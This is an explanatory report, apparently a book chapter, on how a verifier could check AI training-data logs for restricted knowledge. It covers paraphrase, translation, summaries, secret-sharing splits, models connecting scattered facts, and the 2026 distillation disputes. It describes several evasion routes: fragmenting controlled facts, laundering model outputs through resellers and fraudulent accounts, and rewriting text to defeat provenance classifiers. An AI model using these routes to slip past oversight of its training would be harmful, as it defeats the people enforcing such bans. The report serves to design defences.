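| Total | 79.8 bits | 3.0 bits |

The summary holds less than 4% of the report's information, but a skilled repairer might value that part most because it saves investigating up to seven other faults. This summary is close to harmless if an agreement restricts the repair method, but it breaks the rule as fully as the report would if the agreement restricts the finding. A reviewer therefore has to know which of the two the agreement restricts before judging any summary.

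To measure what a summary had kept, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 split it into single claims, mark each claim as true or false against the source article, and then pick out the true claims that were important to the article's main message. They divided the resulting counts by those for a human-written summary.

A verifier could adapt this method but would have to change what it counts. Under the current method, a summary that kept all twelve clock settings could score no better than one that dropped them, because the settings are not part of the main message. The reviewer would instead need to list the controlled claims and check whether the summary states or implies each one.

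The same experiment shows that extra detail in a summary may be false. Yang and colleagues asked their models to summarise articles from memory, giving them only the title and the author. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original articles added false claims but little more of the main content. The EntiGraph model added more of the main content, with a small increase in false claims. A number in a machine-written summary may come from the source or be made up, and only a correct number can be controlled knowledge.

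An entry labelled as a paraphrase may really be a summary. Models can lose information when they rewrite a long document in one go, partly because they tend to limit the length of their output. Moonshot deals with this by splitting each document into pieces, rewriting them in order with the preceding text as context, and joining the results. Without this step, a "paraphrase" of a long report may lose much of its content, while a set of section-by-section summaries may keep nearly all of it. Comparing the length of a rewrite with that of its source gives a reviewer a quick first indication of how much was lost, but a short secret such as the museum's code fits into a summary of any length.

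The training experiments above did not use summaries alone, so they do not show how well a model learns from summaries. If a model needs many varied restatements of a main result before it can use that result, one summary will teach it little, and the reviewer should again look for repetition.

### Translation at the scale of trillions of tokens

NVIDIA's Indian-language corpus is one of several translated datasets with trillions of tokens. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated 155 million English web documents, about 100 billion tokens, into 36 languages. The resulting open dataset has about 4.8 trillion tokens and is the largest openly available source of training text for many of the smaller European languages.

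To test the dataset, Idahl and colleagues trained models with about two billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The models trained on translations needed 72% fewer tokens, on average across five languages, to match the final score of models trained on native text. The researchers acknowledge that translation itself may not have contributed to this gain, because the English source pages had passed a strict quality filter.

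The content survived mediocre translation, which matters more to a verifier. Human raters preferred the output of a large translation model to that of much smaller, older systems. But in Swedish, the only language for which the team trained a model on every version, the models scored almost the same whichever system had translated their training text. A reviewer should therefore not dismiss a clumsy translation as harmless.

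Models trained on the translated data did worse than models trained on native Norwegian text on tests of local knowledge, which covered idioms and quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster. This may be due to the choice of source as much as the translation, since English web pages contain limited material about Norwegian culture.

Every row of the dataset includes the identifier of the web record it came from, so a reviewer can find the English original. Some other synthetic data is harder to trace. *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean and English model, lists roughly 3.5 trillion tokens, about one trillion of them from a single synthetic dataset. Its corpus table gives the generating model and the source collection for that dataset, but not the individual source documents.

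### Evidence that knowledge crosses between languages

Research on cheating in AI tests is the clearest evidence that a model can learn something from a translation and use it in English. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) translated the questions and answers of well-known tests and trained two models to memorise the translations. The table shows some of one model's scores, those of Llama 3 8B, on the original English versions of MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and MathQA, a set of maths problems.

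| Language of the memorised test | MMLU in English | MathQA in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 42.0% |
| German | 65.3% | 88.2% |
| Korean | 68.1% | 81.7% |
| Chinese | 71.1% | 86.6% |
| French | 79.2% | 95.1% |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 94.0% |
| English (the original) | 98.0% | 97.8% |

The Spanish version of MMLU raised Llama's score about half as much as the English original did, and the German version only 4% as much. On MathQA, the translations produced 71% to 95% of the original's improvement, possibly because numerals stay the same in translation. The effect also depends on the model, since the German MMLU questions raised the score of the other model, Qwen1.5-7B, by 13 points. On a third test, of reasoning, memorising the Chinese or Korean version lowered Llama's score. The researchers suspect that Llama's own translations of the test were poor.

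*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026) reports a similar experiment with Arabic, which has a different script from English. Scores on the English MMLU test rose for all four models, from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral 7B but only from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. Gemma's rise from 22.0% to 28.4% means little, because guessing would give 25%. Results were mixed on a reading test that supplies the relevant passage with each question, and Mistral's score fell sharply when it trained on the whole translated test. In both experiments, standard checks for memorised English questions mostly missed the translated ones.

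### Evidence that little crosses

Experiments with invented facts point the other way. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained bilingual models from scratch and mixed in 2,048 made-up facts, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They controlled how often each fact appeared in each language, from never to about 1,000 times, and fitted the equation

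acc_A = α + β_A · N_A + β_B · N_B

Here acc_A is the accuracy on questions in language A, N_A and N_B are the numbers of texts that state the fact in languages A and B, and α is the expected accuracy with no such texts. The ratio β_B/β_A is how much a text in language B contributes to that accuracy, relative to a text in language A.

In models with 360 million parameters, this share was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. In models with seven billion parameters, it reached 5.9%. At these rates, a model would need between 17 and 110 texts in the other language to gain as much as it does from one text in the language of the question. These numbers are approximate because the straight-line equation is only an approximation.

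To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens. No measurable knowledge passed between the copies. When the researchers made matching tokens share half of their internal representation, the value of a text in the other copy rose to 82.7%. This fits the results of Yao and colleagues, since European languages share many word fragments with English. Replacing each Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent before training raised the value of a text from 0.9% to as much as 12.6%. Developers who adopt such methods for efficiency would also weaken the barrier between languages.

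Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested real facts in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They continued training an English-trained model on Persian text, after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 chosen facts. The model then answered correctly in Persian for 39.9% of the facts it knew in English, compared with 59.7% when it was trained on the full Persian text. The English model scored 27.5% before it had seen any Persian, so transfer added only about 12 points. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English data hardly transferred, and much controlled knowledge may be at least that rare.

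The team also tried deleting only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer. The model still answered 48.9% of the questions correctly, probably because it learned the facts from the surrounding text. A developer who removes the sentences that state a controlled fact may therefore leave enough text for a model to learn it.

The studies of test questions and of invented facts used very different training, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Yao's and Abbas's teams took models that had already learned from large amounts of English text and trained them intensively on the questions of a single test. Gaber and colleagues trained models on entirely new facts mixed into billions of tokens of other text. A translation probably does most to reinforce what a model has already partly learned in English and does little to teach it new facts.

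Even so, weak transfer should not reassure a verifier much, because it matters only when the question and the training text are in different languages. A model that learned about Tolbury's clock from a German page could answer in German, and the user could translate the answer. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that bringing other languages into the prompt improved the recall of such facts by up to 21%, without further training. Weak transfer also matters less when someone translates a foreign document into a model's main language, as Moonshot did when it translated mathematical texts into English for Kimi K2.

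### A guide to reviewing log entries

The table assumes that the rewriter kept to the source and added nothing from elsewhere.

| Transformation | What usually survives | What is usually lost | What a reviewer should examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Facts, numbers and procedure | The original wording, and parts of long documents rewritten in one go | The number of different rewrites of the same source, and their length compared with it |
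| Expansion into many texts | Stated facts, along with conclusions that the source only implied | The wording and order of the source | Families of documents about the same names, and claims that follow from a restricted source without appearing in it |
| Summary | The main result | Procedure, exceptions and most numbers | Whether the agreement restricts the result or the method, which numbers remain and whether they are correct, and whether other summaries cover the rest of the source |
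| Translation | Facts, numbers and procedure, even when the translation is clumsy | Idiom, and much of the model's ability to recall new facts in other languages | The source document, the content in the language of the logged text, and restricted sources in other languages |

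## Judging documents that are harmless one by one

A reviewer who follows this guide could approve both the ferry record and the short story about Tolbury, because they reveal the clock's error only when read together. If these were the only documents about the town, the corpus would contain the controlled fact even though no single document did.

### The compilation rule for official secrets

US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that itself qualifies for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The rule is in section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which also requires anyone who summarises classified information to carry over its markings. The order still defines the US rules, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026),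 an article by the government's Information Security Oversight Office.

Some specialists consider such a rule a mistake. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article, points out that an adversary who can collect the unclassified items can make the same compilation. Protecting the compiled version then costs money and damages the credibility of the classification system. The chapter favors the US Department of Energy's "keystone principle", under which nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified, so a classified compilation must contain at least one classified item.

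The US Army applied this principle in a case the chapter describes. A newspaper reporter asked for the resource ratings of all 168 major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The Army refused and immediately changed the regulation to make single ratings confidential. A trial court ordered the release, noting that different people could have requested the ratings one at a time, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1982.

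A compilation rule also needs a threshold. Suppose the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are secret. The chapter repeats an unanswered question from 1982 about whether a list of 23 silos would be secret, or a list of 498 or 499.

A verifier who adopted the compilation rule would have the same difficulty. The keystone principle would be easier to check against a log, because the verifier could search for one kind of key document. But the agreement's drafters would have to identify every dangerous combination in advance, and the key document might be as ordinary as a ferry timetable.

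### Databases that give away what they withhold

Database designers distinguish two related problems. The inference problem arises when a user works out a restricted value from permitted answers. The aggregation problem arises when a collection is more sensitive than any of its entries, as with the silos.

Suppose a library's payroll database withholds individual salaries but answers questions about groups of five or more people. A user asks for the total salary of all twelve employees and gets $480,000, then asks for the total for the eleven hired before this year and gets $445,000. By subtracting, the user learns that the newest employee earns $35,000, even though each answer was acceptable on its own.

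The database could keep a record of past questions and refuse any that would complete a calculation like this one, or it could add a small random error to each total. The library can do this because it controls the program that gives every answer. These defences are still incomplete, because the program has no record of what the user has learned elsewhere. Someone who already knows eleven of the salaries needs only the first total. With training data, the model may receive all the pieces, and a reviewer has to consider them alongside everything else it has learned.

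Language models have made it much easier to infer facts that are not stated outright. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy, describes how the models can infer a person's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation. In April 2025, ChatGPT users uploaded photos of dimly lit bars and random street corners, and the newest models often identified the place correctly. A verifier could use the same ability to work out what a set of logged documents reveals.

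### When each part is random

Each payroll total contains some information about the missing salary, but in secret sharing, a technique from cryptography, each part can contain no information about the secret.

Let the secret S be a digit from 0 to 9. Pick another digit A at random, without regard to S, so that all ten values are equally likely. Then choose the digit B so that

A + B = S, keeping only the last digit of the sum.

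If the secret is 7 and A is 4, then B is 3. If A is 9, then B is 8, because 9 + 8 = 17, which ends in 7. Someone who sees only A learns nothing about the secret, because A was chosen independently of it. The same is true of someone who sees only B. When B is 3, the secret is 7 if A was 4, 8 if A was 5, and so on, with exactly one value of A for each possible secret. Every value of A was equally likely, so each secret is still as likely as it was before.

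If all ten secrets are equally likely at the start, the mutual information is

I(S; A) = I(S; B) = 0, but I(S; A, B) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

The result extends to any number of parts. If all but the last of n digits are random, and the last is set so that all n add up to the secret, then any n − 1 of them reveal nothing about the secret.

The data processing inequality implies that a test of A alone or B alone reveals nothing about S, however much computing power it uses, so checking documents one at a time cannot work here. A verifier could try checking pairs, but a corpus the size of Yandex's, at a thousand tokens per document, has about 150 quintillion pairs. Any two digits also have a sum, so a verifier who does not know which documents belong together would find every possible secret many times over.

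When prohibited knowledge is split across documents that are harmless one by one, the parts are useless to the developer until something joins the right ones. If a program joins them before ingestion, the log contains a document with the result. If code in the recorded pipeline joins them, a verifier can inspect that code. Otherwise the model has to make the connection, either during training or when it answers a question, perhaps with help from its user. How much a verifier can miss in the log therefore depends partly on how well models can connect the parts.

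### What models could infer in 2024

*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) describes out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires reasoning, without that reasoning appearing in the text the model is working on. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested a form of this that is directly relevant to a ban. It tested whether a model could use hints scattered across its remaining training documents to recover a fact that had been removed from the data.

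In one task, the researchers trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, and four other numbers stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that the model could not identify it from a nearby city. They also added small errors to the distances to stop the model from matching them with figures it had memorised. None of the training documents identified a hidden city.

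They trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 this way, each on 25,225 examples, or 5,045 per hidden city. The copies then answered questions without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. When asked which city a number stood for, they named the right one 56% of the time on average. They also gave an average probability of 57% to the correct local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

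The table shows all five tasks.

| Task | What a training document contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance or direction between a numbered city and a known one | Which city the number stood for | Correct 56% of the time |
| Coins | The outcome of a coin flip | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but the probabilities from 22 of 24 trained models showed whether the coin's bias was 70% or 80% |
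| Functions | An input and output of a named but undefined function, such as 19 and 6 | The rule, here "divide by three and round down" | Stated most simple rules, but struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two of five possible functions produced the data | Better than guessing, but poor |
| Parity learning | Whether a sum of hidden values, each 0 or 1, was odd or even | The individual values | 80% average probability for the correct value |

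Parity learning comes closest to secret sharing. If X1, X2 and X3 are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing that their sum is odd reveals nothing about any one of them. If another document shows that X1 + X2 is also odd, X3 must be 0. GPT-3.5 inferred hidden values from sums like these, although every document about X3 used the same label, which helped.

GPT-4, the larger model, did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave it. They left out the functions task because of the cost. GPT-4's average error in predicting distances was about 180 km, and GPT-3.5's was about 280 km.

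GPT-3.5 did much worse on complex structures. It could often write down a rule such as x + 14, but it had trouble with rules that combined multiplication and addition. It exceeded the baseline by only 6% when applying one learned function to the result of another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting two. The researchers thought models of that time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge in practice, because that would take much more complex reasoning. They also noted that real training data contains many irrelevant documents, which could make the task harder, although the variety of that data might help.

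The models received far more text than the problem required. Three accurate distances from well-chosen cities can fix a point on the globe, but each hidden city had thousands of examples. The researchers did not investigate how few examples would have been enough. In this experiment, at least, the hints would have been easy to notice in a log, because thousands of documents mentioned the same unknown name.

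A model reviewing a set of documents may also find no hidden fact in them even if another model could learn one by training on them. The researchers put up to 200 of the training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions, again without written reasoning. It did worse than it had after training on the documents, and it essentially failed the location, coin and parity tasks.

### Joining two facts learned separately

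Many useful conclusions need only two facts, where the answer to one question leads to the next. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented several hundred sets of such facts. In one set, separate training examples stated that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers worded each fact 30 different ways and then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in.

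All four models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, did well when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though they had learned the individual facts perfectly.

Llama did answer some of the questions immediately when both facts appeared in the same training document. Unrelated text between the two facts could lower its accuracy, but the correct answers were still more probable than chance would predict.

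Llama could also combine an invented fact with a real one from its earlier training. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained it on the invented fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. The researchers could not explain why this worked when combining two invented facts did not. This result is more worrying for a verifier, because a model trained on most published science may lack only one piece of a restricted method.

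*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested longer chains of real facts with written reasoning switched off, counting only chains in which the model knew every fact. Recent open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families joined two remembered facts 37% to 64% of the time, but completed chains of four or more at most 12% of the time. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, the same models joined two facts every time and three at least 94% of the time.

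Part of the difficulty may come from how developers build and train models. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used an artificial corpus to test questions that require combining two facts through a linking name. That name appeared in no two-step training example. The standard transformer design for language models answered almost none of these questions. The researchers then built models that process the text twice and pass the linking name to the second round. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly after being trained to predict only the answers. When the models were trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, their accuracy rose and then declined, although they still recalled both facts.

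The newest commercial models seem much better at this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tests from September 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer without written reasoning. Astra got every question right on a lookup task with chains of up to ten steps, while the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 63%. This was the easier version of the problem if the prompt supplied the links, but informal tests with questions about real-world facts suggest that Astra can also chain several facts from memory. Results from open models therefore probably understate what a leading developer's model can do.

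These limits apply only when a model has to answer immediately, and current models usually reason in writing first. Models from 2024 could already combine two invented facts that way. A verifier should therefore assume that a model can combine any two facts it remembers, as long as the question makes clear which facts are needed.

Many questions do not spell out the steps needed to answer them. Asking for the birthplace of Russ's spouse makes both steps clear, but asking how fast Tolbury's clock runs gives no hint that the answer involves a ferry. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. One always replied in German, another gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and the third used words that began with vowels. The researchers then showed the model sample replies, as if it had written them, and asked for its name.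 The model correctly connected the replies to a name only for the German-speaking chatbot.

A model may also make wrong connections. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes both correct and false inferences from new facts to a single mechanism, which associates ideas whether or not they are related. A model asked to assemble scattered fragments might therefore give a convincing but false answer. This gives some protection when the user cannot test the answer, but little when a simple experiment would expose a mistake.

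### Reviewing documents in groups

Judging documents one at a time can miss what they reveal together, so a verifier could review the log by topic. Software would group documents on the same subject, and an expert or another model would judge what each group reveals. A reviewing model should write out its reasoning. When the models that Detkov and colleagues tested did not write out theirs, they connected chains of six facts in a prompt at most 29% of the time if the names were invented, and 36% to 71% of the time if the names were real.

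*Classification of Compilations of Information* advises officials to assume that the reader is an expert in the field and knows all the related information that is already public. By the same standard, a reviewer of training data has to consider each cluster together with the rest of the published science in the corpus.

Sorting 17.5 billion documents into clusters of 1,000 would produce 17.5 million clusters. If an automatic reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of them, experts would have 175,000 false alarms to clear. At an hour each, clearing them would take one person almost a century of full-time work. A verifier could review only the clusters near a controlled subject, but false alarms are most likely in those clusters, because harmless documents there discuss the same materials, people and methods.

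Topic clusters can also separate documents that belong together. Software would probably put the Tolbury ferry record with other timetables and the short story with fiction. Clustering by shared names and dates could bring them together, but the clusters would then overlap heavily because millions of unrelated documents mention 3 May.

### Limiting the number of related fragments

An agreement could also limit how many documents on a controlled subject the developer may use. US nuclear officials described something similar in 1959, according to *Classification of Compilations of Information*. Enough shipping records together would reveal an important total, even though each might show only a trivial quantity of material. The officials therefore wanted to classify enough of the records that the rest would not reveal the total.

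A limit works best when the secret is a statistical pattern. In *Connecting the Dots*, a model needed at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. No model, however capable, could do this as reliably from a corpus with only 50 flips.

Limits are much less effective for exact facts. Two documents are enough to reveal the error of Tolbury's clock, so a limit could prevent this only by allowing just one document about either the town's clock or its ferry. A limit that strict on a branch of medicine or chemistry would exclude a great deal of harmless text and make the model worse at legitimate work. A looser limit has the same problem as in the missile silo example, because a developer with 499 revealing documents would comply with a limit of 500.

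The verifier would also have to decide how to count paraphrases of the same fragment. Counting every one would be safer, since varied restatements help a model learn, but this would penalise developers who rewrite ordinary text for good reasons.

### Inspecting the code that loads the data

Data-loading code determines which texts a model sees together during training. Verifiers have reason to examine it, because Llama combined invented facts without writing out its reasoning only when the facts had appeared in the same training document. Loaders often pack several documents into one training sequence. This may not have the same effect as putting the facts in a single document, but a verifier should check whether the code groups related documents and whether the model can use one document to predict the next.

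The loader code is far smaller than the corpus, and some loaders are simple to describe. For example, in the last phase of training, Sirovatka and colleagues used one that drew pieces of documents at random from a buffer. A verifier should ask for an explanation if a loader selects or arranges documents by their content, or computes new text from several of them. Replaying selected segments would then help show that the code under review was the code that ran.

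Many of these warning signs will have innocent explanations. Developers change the mixture of subjects during training, and they may group related documents to teach a model to handle long texts. To tell which signs are innocent, skilled engineers would need to inspect code that developers treat as a trade secret, and repeat the inspection whenever the code changed. An agreement could reduce this work by requiring developers to use a simple loader that combines documents only at random, and to declare any exceptions before training.

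Inspecting code can reveal prohibited knowledge even when each part is random, but only if a program joins the parts. If the model joins them itself, the verifier has no code to read and must question the finished model. A wrong answer would then be weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because it may have learned every part but need a better question, or time to reason, to join them.

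## Judging text generated by another model

A paraphrase, a translation and a fragment all have a source, so a verifier who holds the restricted report can at least compare the two texts, but text that a model writes from memory has no source document. Suppose a company trains a generator on the Tolbury report and later asks it for short guides to a thousand harbour towns. The guide to Tolbury warns visitors that the tower clock is four minutes fast. The generator wrote the guide without the report in its input, and the guide is new, so the verifier has no reference copy to compare it with.

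If a second developer adds the guides to its corpus, its log will correctly record their hashes and perhaps the generator's name, but not what the generator had learned. The verifier therefore has to find that out, which is much harder than checking a document.

### What a generator can pass on

Let G be a generated text, W the generator's weights and P the prompt, including any document the generator received to work from. Then

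I(K; G) ≤ I(K; W, P)

The data processing inequality applies here too, with the weights and the prompt in place of the source document. It holds as long as the random numbers the generator uses to pick its words are independent of K.

The inequality could let a verifier check one model instead of every page it generates, because if the weights and the prompts hold no information about K, neither does the output, however long it is. Information in the weights doesn't always reach the output, though. A generator that learned the Tolbury report will mostly write about other things, so a verifier who rejected all of its output would cause label creep.

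In practice, a verifier usually has G, sometimes has P and rarely has W. Many companies keep their weights secret and publish little about their training data. The company behind the generator may not be a party to the agreement, in which case it has no duty to answer questions.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In 2026, US companies and officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. These disputes are about terms of service and national advantage, not a ban on controlled knowledge, but a verifier of such a ban would face the same question of whether a developer trained on a particular model's text.

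In February, the US developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges more than 16 million exchanges (requests with their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, a White House memo alleged a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign by China, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to US lawmakers that alleged 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

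In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused those four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made similar accusations against seven Chinese companies that month. The table shows the number of exchanges Anthropic says it observed.

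| Company | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime and MiniMax | No figure | No period |

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described another campaign that had begun by early July. OpenAI linked parts of it to people associated with Moonshot.

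On 27 July, days after a White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's most advanced model, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that the US claims "lack factual basis and legal grounds". The ministry repeated this on 9 September and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

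*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian attributed the allegations against Alibaba to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper's request for comment. Anthropic accused SenseTime itself less than three months later.

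Both sides accept distillation as an ordinary technique, and Anthropic calls it legitimate in both of its reports. A verifier who finds another model's output in a log therefore still has to determine whether it contains controlled knowledge before calling it a violation of a ban.

### What evidence the accusers published

In its February report, Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure that sent the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot and, for MiniMax, the timing fitted the company's published product plans. The report doesn't reproduce these records, so outsiders cannot check the matches. Anthropic may have good reasons for withholding them, since they would reveal how it detects abuse.

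The US agencies name companies, models and dates, but they give their conclusions about each company without the data behind them. At least one detail cannot be right. NSA, CISA and FBI list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025. The general accusation could still be true, but the error shows why a verifier should ask for the underlying records even when the source is a government.

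Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI "did not offer hard evidence" for the link to Moonshot. The Chinese ministry named no American company and cited no evidence in its counter-accusation, as The Straits Times reported it. Anthropic's allegations are at least specific enough for an investigator with access to both companies' records to confirm or refute.

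Almost all the evidence that Anthropic describes comes from watching its own service. To prove that a developer trained on Claude's answers, someone would have to connect this evidence of text leaving the generator to a custody log's record of text entering a corpus. Anthropic does make some claims about what happened after the text left its service. For example, it alleges that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which would have given Anthropic an unusual view of what happened to the text.

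A verifier with a custody log could look for that connection directly if the generator's owner had kept copies of its outputs. The owner would hash the copies, and the verifier would search the log for the same hashes. Only in this situation would generated text have a reference copy. The search would find only unaltered text, and Anthropic alleges that Zhipu and Xiaomi cleaned or restructured the exchanges before using them.

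### Why resale hides the generator

A developer can also obtain a model's answers without contacting the model's owner. Uren describes a grey market of intermediaries in China that resell access to American models. Their customers include students, professors, software developers, hobbyists and AI companies. Some intermediaries sell their records of requests and answers to companies that train models, and Uren calls these records "just a happy by-product" of the trade. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought such records from data vendors, and that intermediaries often save conversations without the users' knowledge.

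Suppose a student asks an American model, through an intermediary, how tower clocks work. The intermediary stores the answer and sells it to a vendor along with a million others. The vendor removes the names and sells the collection to a developer, who logs it as a purchased set of conversations. The model's owner saw only a student's question, and the developer may not know which model wrote the answer. Even if every party's records are accurate, no single party's records would connect the developer to the model.

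Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that this is harder to stop than direct extraction. Even direct extraction can be difficult to distinguish from other use. Anthropic says one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts mixed extraction requests with requests from unrelated customers. A typical request looked harmless on its own, and the pattern was visible only across tens of thousands of them. A verifier who receives the answers in a shuffled corpus doesn't have the account and timing data that revealed the pattern.

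The name of the generator may also be wrong. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as the work of its own Kimi model. It alleges something similar about DeepSeek. If this is true, a customer who built a dataset from those answers would have named Kimi as the generator in good faith. Uren reports the reverse, that some resellers charge for a leading American model but pass requests to a cheaper one. A verifier should treat the generator's name in a log entry as a claim to check, and lineage records will help only if they cover the sellers as well.

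Resold conversations raise a further problem because they include what users wrote. In the inequality above, K can enter the text through the prompt P even if the weights W are clean. If someone pastes a restricted report into a chat and asks for a summary, the transcript contains the report even if the generator was never trained on it. According to Anthropic, the conversations that Chinese companies sent to Claude included internal company documents and the personal data of hundreds of people. Approving a generator is therefore not enough to approve a collection of conversations with it.

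### Recognising a generator from its text

When the records are missing or unreliable, the verifier might try to identify the generator from the text itself. Models differ in vocabulary and phrasing, and software can learn to recognise these differences. Armstrong (2026) tested this in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, using 16,384 passages about financial risk from each of seven language models. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs identified the right model 98.7% of the time, while guessing would have been right about 14% of the time.

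Armstrong then had other models rewrite the passages while keeping their broad content, and ran the same classifier on the results.

| Version of the passages | Correct generator named |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% |

A neural classifier did no better on the last version, where its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 9.4%, which is worse than guessing. This is because the wording of a rewritten text comes mostly from the model that rewrote it, while the content, which is what the verifier cares about, still comes from the original generator.

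Classifiers can regain accuracy if they are trained on the rewriting methods used. When Armstrong trained one on examples of all the methods, it was right more than 99% of the time. When one method was left out of training, accuracy on that method averaged 95.7%, and it fell to 83.4% when the missing method was the change of style. These accuracies are much higher than those in the table, but a verifier could rely on them only if the developer had used a method similar to those in the classifier's training data. All the methods in the experiment belonged to the same family, and all the text was about one subject.

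Pooling results from many documents can compensate for weak results on single ones only if the errors don't all point to the same wrong model. If the errors are spread across several models, the model that generated a dataset of 10,000 paraphrases might still receive the most votes, even though the classifier was wrong about many of the documents. Armstrong also tested a classifier that could decline to name a model when it was uncertain. After the change of style, it still gave a single wrong name for 41% of passages on average, and for 86% of the passages from one model. Pooling those votes would lead a verifier to confidently accuse the wrong company.

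Telling machine-written text from human text was much easier, and accuracy remained almost perfect after every kind of rewriting. But the human text was paragraphs from company filings and the machine text was summaries, so the classifier may partly have been detecting the difference between filings and summaries. Knowing that a text is machine-written would be of little use to a verifier anyway, because modern corpora openly contain trillions of machine-written tokens.

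Another approach is to test the finished model. Xie, Song and colleagues (2025) did this for image classifiers in *Training Data Provenance Verification*. To find out whether a suspect model had learned from a certain image generator, they trained a comparison model on that generator's images and tested both models on new images from the same generator. If the suspect model did about as well as the comparison model, they concluded that it had trained on the generator's output. This method was right more than 99% of the time across four generators. However, it requires access to the suspected generator, and a language model's corpus mixes text from many generators and human writers, so the image results are weak evidence of how well the method would work for language models.

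Even if the verifier knew for certain which model wrote the text, they would still need to know whether that model had learned the controlled knowledge.

### What a model can learn beyond the content

So far, the concern has been information that a careful reader could find in the generated text. Some evidence suggests that a model can also learn things from generated text that such a reader would not find.

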